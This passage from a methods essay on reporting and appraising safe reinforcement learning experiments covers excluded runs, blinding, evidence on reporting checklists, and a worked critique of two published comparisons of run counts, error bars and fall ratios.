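| Both outcomes, with intervals | "B was safe in 84 of 90 runs and A in 70, a difference of 16 points (95 per cent interval 5 to 26). Among completed runs, B's mean reward was 2.1 lower (0.9 to 3.3)." | "B is significantly safer, with comparable reward." |
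| Worst runs | "B's four completed unsafe runs ended with costs of 26, 29, 44 and 90." | "B satisfies the constraint on average." |
| Violations during training | "B's average episode cost was above the limit for 22 per cent of training, and A's for 15 per cent." | "B converges to a safe policy." |
| Number of tests | "We ran one primary test and six secondary ones, and did not correct the secondary p-values." | "Stars mark p < 0.05." |
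| Data and code | "The archive contains the code, the configuration files and one row for every started run." | "Code is available on request." |

Excluded runs need the most explanation. Animal researchers often drop rats that do badly in a maze, and Patterson and colleagues point out that this has some justification, because certain genes are known to cause poor performance on particular tasks. Researchers have no such knowledge about a training run that does badly, so a low score is not a reason to exclude it.

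Some trial items have no equivalent in a simulation, including consent, recruitment dates, random assignment and the involvement of patients in planning.

Only some of the reasons for blinding in drug trials apply to reinforcement learning. Patients who know they are taking a new drug may report feeling better, but a policy's score does not depend on what anyone believes about it. Researchers' beliefs can still influence which runs they investigate, which outliers they question and which analysis they prefer. To prevent this, a colleague can replace the method names in the results file with X and Y and withhold the key until the exclusions and analysis are final. This may fail if one method is easy to recognise, as unconstrained PPO often is from its high safety cost. Researchers can also write the analysis script on data with randomly shuffled method labels, so that nobody can adjust it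 to favour a particular method. Blinding adds less when researchers have already deposited the script and the rules for failed runs.

### Whether checklists improve studies

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations of the CONSORT reporting checklist, covering 16,604 trials, in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials published in medical journals?* They compared journals that endorse the checklist with journals that don't. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five differences were significant. For example, 45 per cent of trials in endorsing journals adequately described how they concealed the next treatment assignment from recruiters, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere. Journals were not randomly assigned to endorse CONSORT, so better submissions or stricter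 editors may explain the differences.

A randomised experiment with another checklist was less encouraging. Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines*, studied 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to PLOS ONE. The journal asked a random half of the authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist. No manuscript in either group complied fully. Compliance clearly improved on only one part of the checklist, the description of how the animals were kept, where it rose from 52 to 74 per cent.

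Machine learning conferences have their own checklists. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, and Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. Nearly 75 per cent of accepted papers came with code, up from about 50 per cent the previous year. The conference also began to encourage code submission in 2019, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to the checklist. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Error bars were marked as not applicable to the results in more than a third of submissions.

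In the 2025 NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper reports suitable, correctly defined error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under its guidance, they should state what source of variation the bars capture and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. But the checklist sets no minimum number of training runs, and authors may answer "no" if they give a reason.

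These studies measured what authors reported, not whether they ran better experiments. Authors can truthfully answer that they report error bars even if they calculated the bars from episodes instead of runs.

### Checking a published comparison

A reader with limited time can go through a paper in this order:

1. Compare the headline claim with everything the authors tested. A task or condition that appears only in the appendix may have given a worse result.
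2. Check that reward means the same thing for every method. A method that adds a bonus to its own reward can look better just because the bonus is included in its score.
3. Count each method's runs. Unequal or unexplained numbers may mean that the authors added runs after seeing results.
4. Check that the results include every run. Phrases such as "successful runs" or "converged runs" mean that some are missing.
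5. Find out where the baseline results came from. If the authors copied them from another paper, the simulator version, training length or cost limit may differ. If they ran the baselines themselves, look for the tuning budget.
6. Find the definition of the shaded bands. Without one, a narrow band could be a standard error, and it could be based on episodes instead of runs.
7. Look for more than mean cost. Without the safe-run share, the worst runs and the cost during training, a safe average can hide dangerous policies.
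8. Count the tests, then recalculate one or two numbers from others in the paper.

Readers also need to check whether a learning curve is plotted by episode or by step, because the choice can change how agents compare. Patterson and colleagues describe an agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode, while another finds the goal in 100 steps. The first agent can seem to learn much faster when the curves are plotted by episode, because it is nearly perfect in its second episode, but the difference may disappear when they are plotted by step.

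Several of these signs appear in the paper by Tetteh and Fleming, whose early-warning method was the example of counting episodes as runs. On their racetrack task, the full method adds a confidence weight that reduces the warning when the image model is unsure. On the hardest level, this method's mean cost is 30.5 from three seeds in one table, above the limit of 25, and 22.5 from five seeds in another. They added two of the five seeds after submitting the paper, and most of the other methods still have three seeds. PPO-PID is listed with five seeds in the text but three in the table's caption.

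The number of seeds was not the only thing that changed. If the first three runs averaged 30.5 and all five averaged 22.5, the two new runs would have to average 10.5. The standard deviation of the five would then be at least 11, but Tetteh and Fleming report 5.9. The first three results must therefore have changed too, perhaps because the five-seed table uses a recalibrated confidence weight. A reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new calibration and how much from the extra seeds.

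The added seeds also changed the statistical conclusion. With three runs per method, the test of whether the confidence weight reduces cost gave p = 0.30. With five runs of one method and three of the other, it gave p = 0.018, the lowest value possible with that many runs. The same table reports eight tests, so a Bonferroni correction would require p below about 0.006, which none of them could reach with so few runs. Tetteh and Fleming say they pre-registered the directions of their tests, but a reader would need a dated record to confirm this.

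The reward figures raise a bigger doubt. On the hardest level, plain PPO earned 1.3, while three methods that use the image model's separate reward score earned 63.8 or 63.9, with standard deviations of only 0.2 or 0.3. At every step, these methods add a bonus of 0.1 times that score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the view matches descriptions of good driving. Tetteh and Fleming calculate the danger score with the same formula, and it averaged about 0.60 in one of their driving tasks. A reward score of that size would add 60 points over 1,000 steps. The published reward therefore probably includes the bonus. If so, most of the gap between these methods and PPO is weak evidence that they drive better.

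Tetteh and Fleming also do well to list their seeds, include tasks on which the method did not help, and report that a larger image model gave worse results. Readers can see that the first three results changed only because the tables from both stages were published.

### A worked appraisal

Daneshmand and colleagues' paper is a better example. They claim that, given an existing recovery controller, their method, SafeExplorer, greatly reduces falls during training compared with ordinary PPO. The appendix gives enough detail to recalculate the published ratios (top row below) under other assumptions.

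| PPO's falls divided by SafeExplorer's | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 255 | 43 | 21 |
| Including falls while training the controller | 21 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| SafeExplorer's falls from a second batch of runs | 118 | 89 | 19 |
| Controller takes over later | 34 | 32 | 1.6 |

Daneshmand and colleagues calculated the second row themselves. It is the relevant row for a team that must train a new controller on the robot and will use it only once. If 40 training runs share the controller, the ratios rise to 200, 29 and 18. A team that can train the controller in simulation may reasonably ignore the falls during that training.

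The bottom row shows how much the method's advantage depends on when the controller takes over. The method lets the robot move further from upright as training goes on, up to a maximum distance that Daneshmand and colleagues set by hand without a systematic search. With larger maximum distances, the advantage is much smaller. On Go1, the larger distance meant the controller almost never intervened, so the method was effectively ordinary PPO. They report this, but the headline ratios apply only to the distances they chose.

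The paper does well on run counts. Its main results use ten seeds per method and exclude no runs, and it marks the few appendix results that use fewer seeds. The second batch in the table also has ten runs per task and uses the main settings. Daneshmand and colleagues warn that falls can differ noticeably between such batches because a few runs fall very often.

Mean reward also differed between the batches. On HalfCheetah it was 3,855 in the main batch and 4,770 in the second (p ≈ 0.02, from Welch's test on the published means and standard deviations), and on Ant it was 2,698 and 2,936 (p ≈ 0.03). Both differences could be chance, or something besides the seeds may have changed between the batches. PPO's falls on HalfCheetah varied too, averaging 3,899 in the first set of runs and 5,505 in the second. The HalfCheetah ratio ranges from 118 to 360 depending on which batches we compare, so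 the figure of 255 is much less certain than it looks, though the reduction is very large in every case.

Daneshmand and colleagues' treatment of baselines is mixed. They adapted two earlier recovery methods to use the same learning algorithm and controller as their own, then tried three values of one setting for each. Tuning helped in some cases. Safe Legged, one of the adapted methods, earned a higher reward than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah (4,427 against 3,855), but it had 738 falls to SafeExplorer's 15. On Go1, none of the 59 tuning runs reached SafeExplorer's average reward.

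CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, ran with the default settings of the OmniSafe library and a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. On Go1, CPO ended with 0.96 falls per episode. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that the poor safety of these methods on the harder tasks "is not under-tuning", because the methods broke their own limits. But a badly tuned method could also break its limit, so only a search over both methods' settings could support that conclusion.

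The reporting of safety and uncertainty is good. The tables label the number after ± as a standard deviation, and the learning curves show the range from the lowest run to the highest, so the worst run is visible. Reward means the same thing for every method. Daneshmand and colleagues also tested the final policies with the recovery controller switched off. On Ant, SafeExplorer's policies fell 90 times on average in this test, and PPO's fell 939 times. In a separate check on Go1, SafeExplorer's policies earned about 11 per cent less reward without the controller, so they still partly relied on it.

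They also kept a success threshold that no method in the main comparison reached on average. They had taken the threshold, a reward of 4,800 on HalfCheetah, from the standard version of the task. Their version ends an episode when the robot falls, which makes that score harder to reach. They left the threshold unchanged because lowering it after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of a fixed threshold, and they added results for other thresholds.

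The first check on the list is for tasks missing from the headline. Here, the missing task is a fourth robot, Walker2D, which appears mainly in the appendix. Of the 11 combinations of controller, distance measure and maximum distance tested on Walker2D, the best reduced falls by a factor of 3.9 but earned 25 per cent less reward than PPO. With either of two weaker controllers, the robot fell about three times as often as with PPO alone and learned almost nothing. Daneshmand and colleagues mention this failure in their discussion and recommend testing a controller before relying on it. The abstract gives results for only the other three robots, so someone who reads only the abstract would not learn that a poor controller can make training more dangerous.

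The reproducibility statement refers readers to the full algorithm, settings and task descriptions, which should allow another team to repeat the experiments. A file with one row per run, including its seed, batch and software version, would also help readers investigate why the two batches differ, without having to repeat any training.
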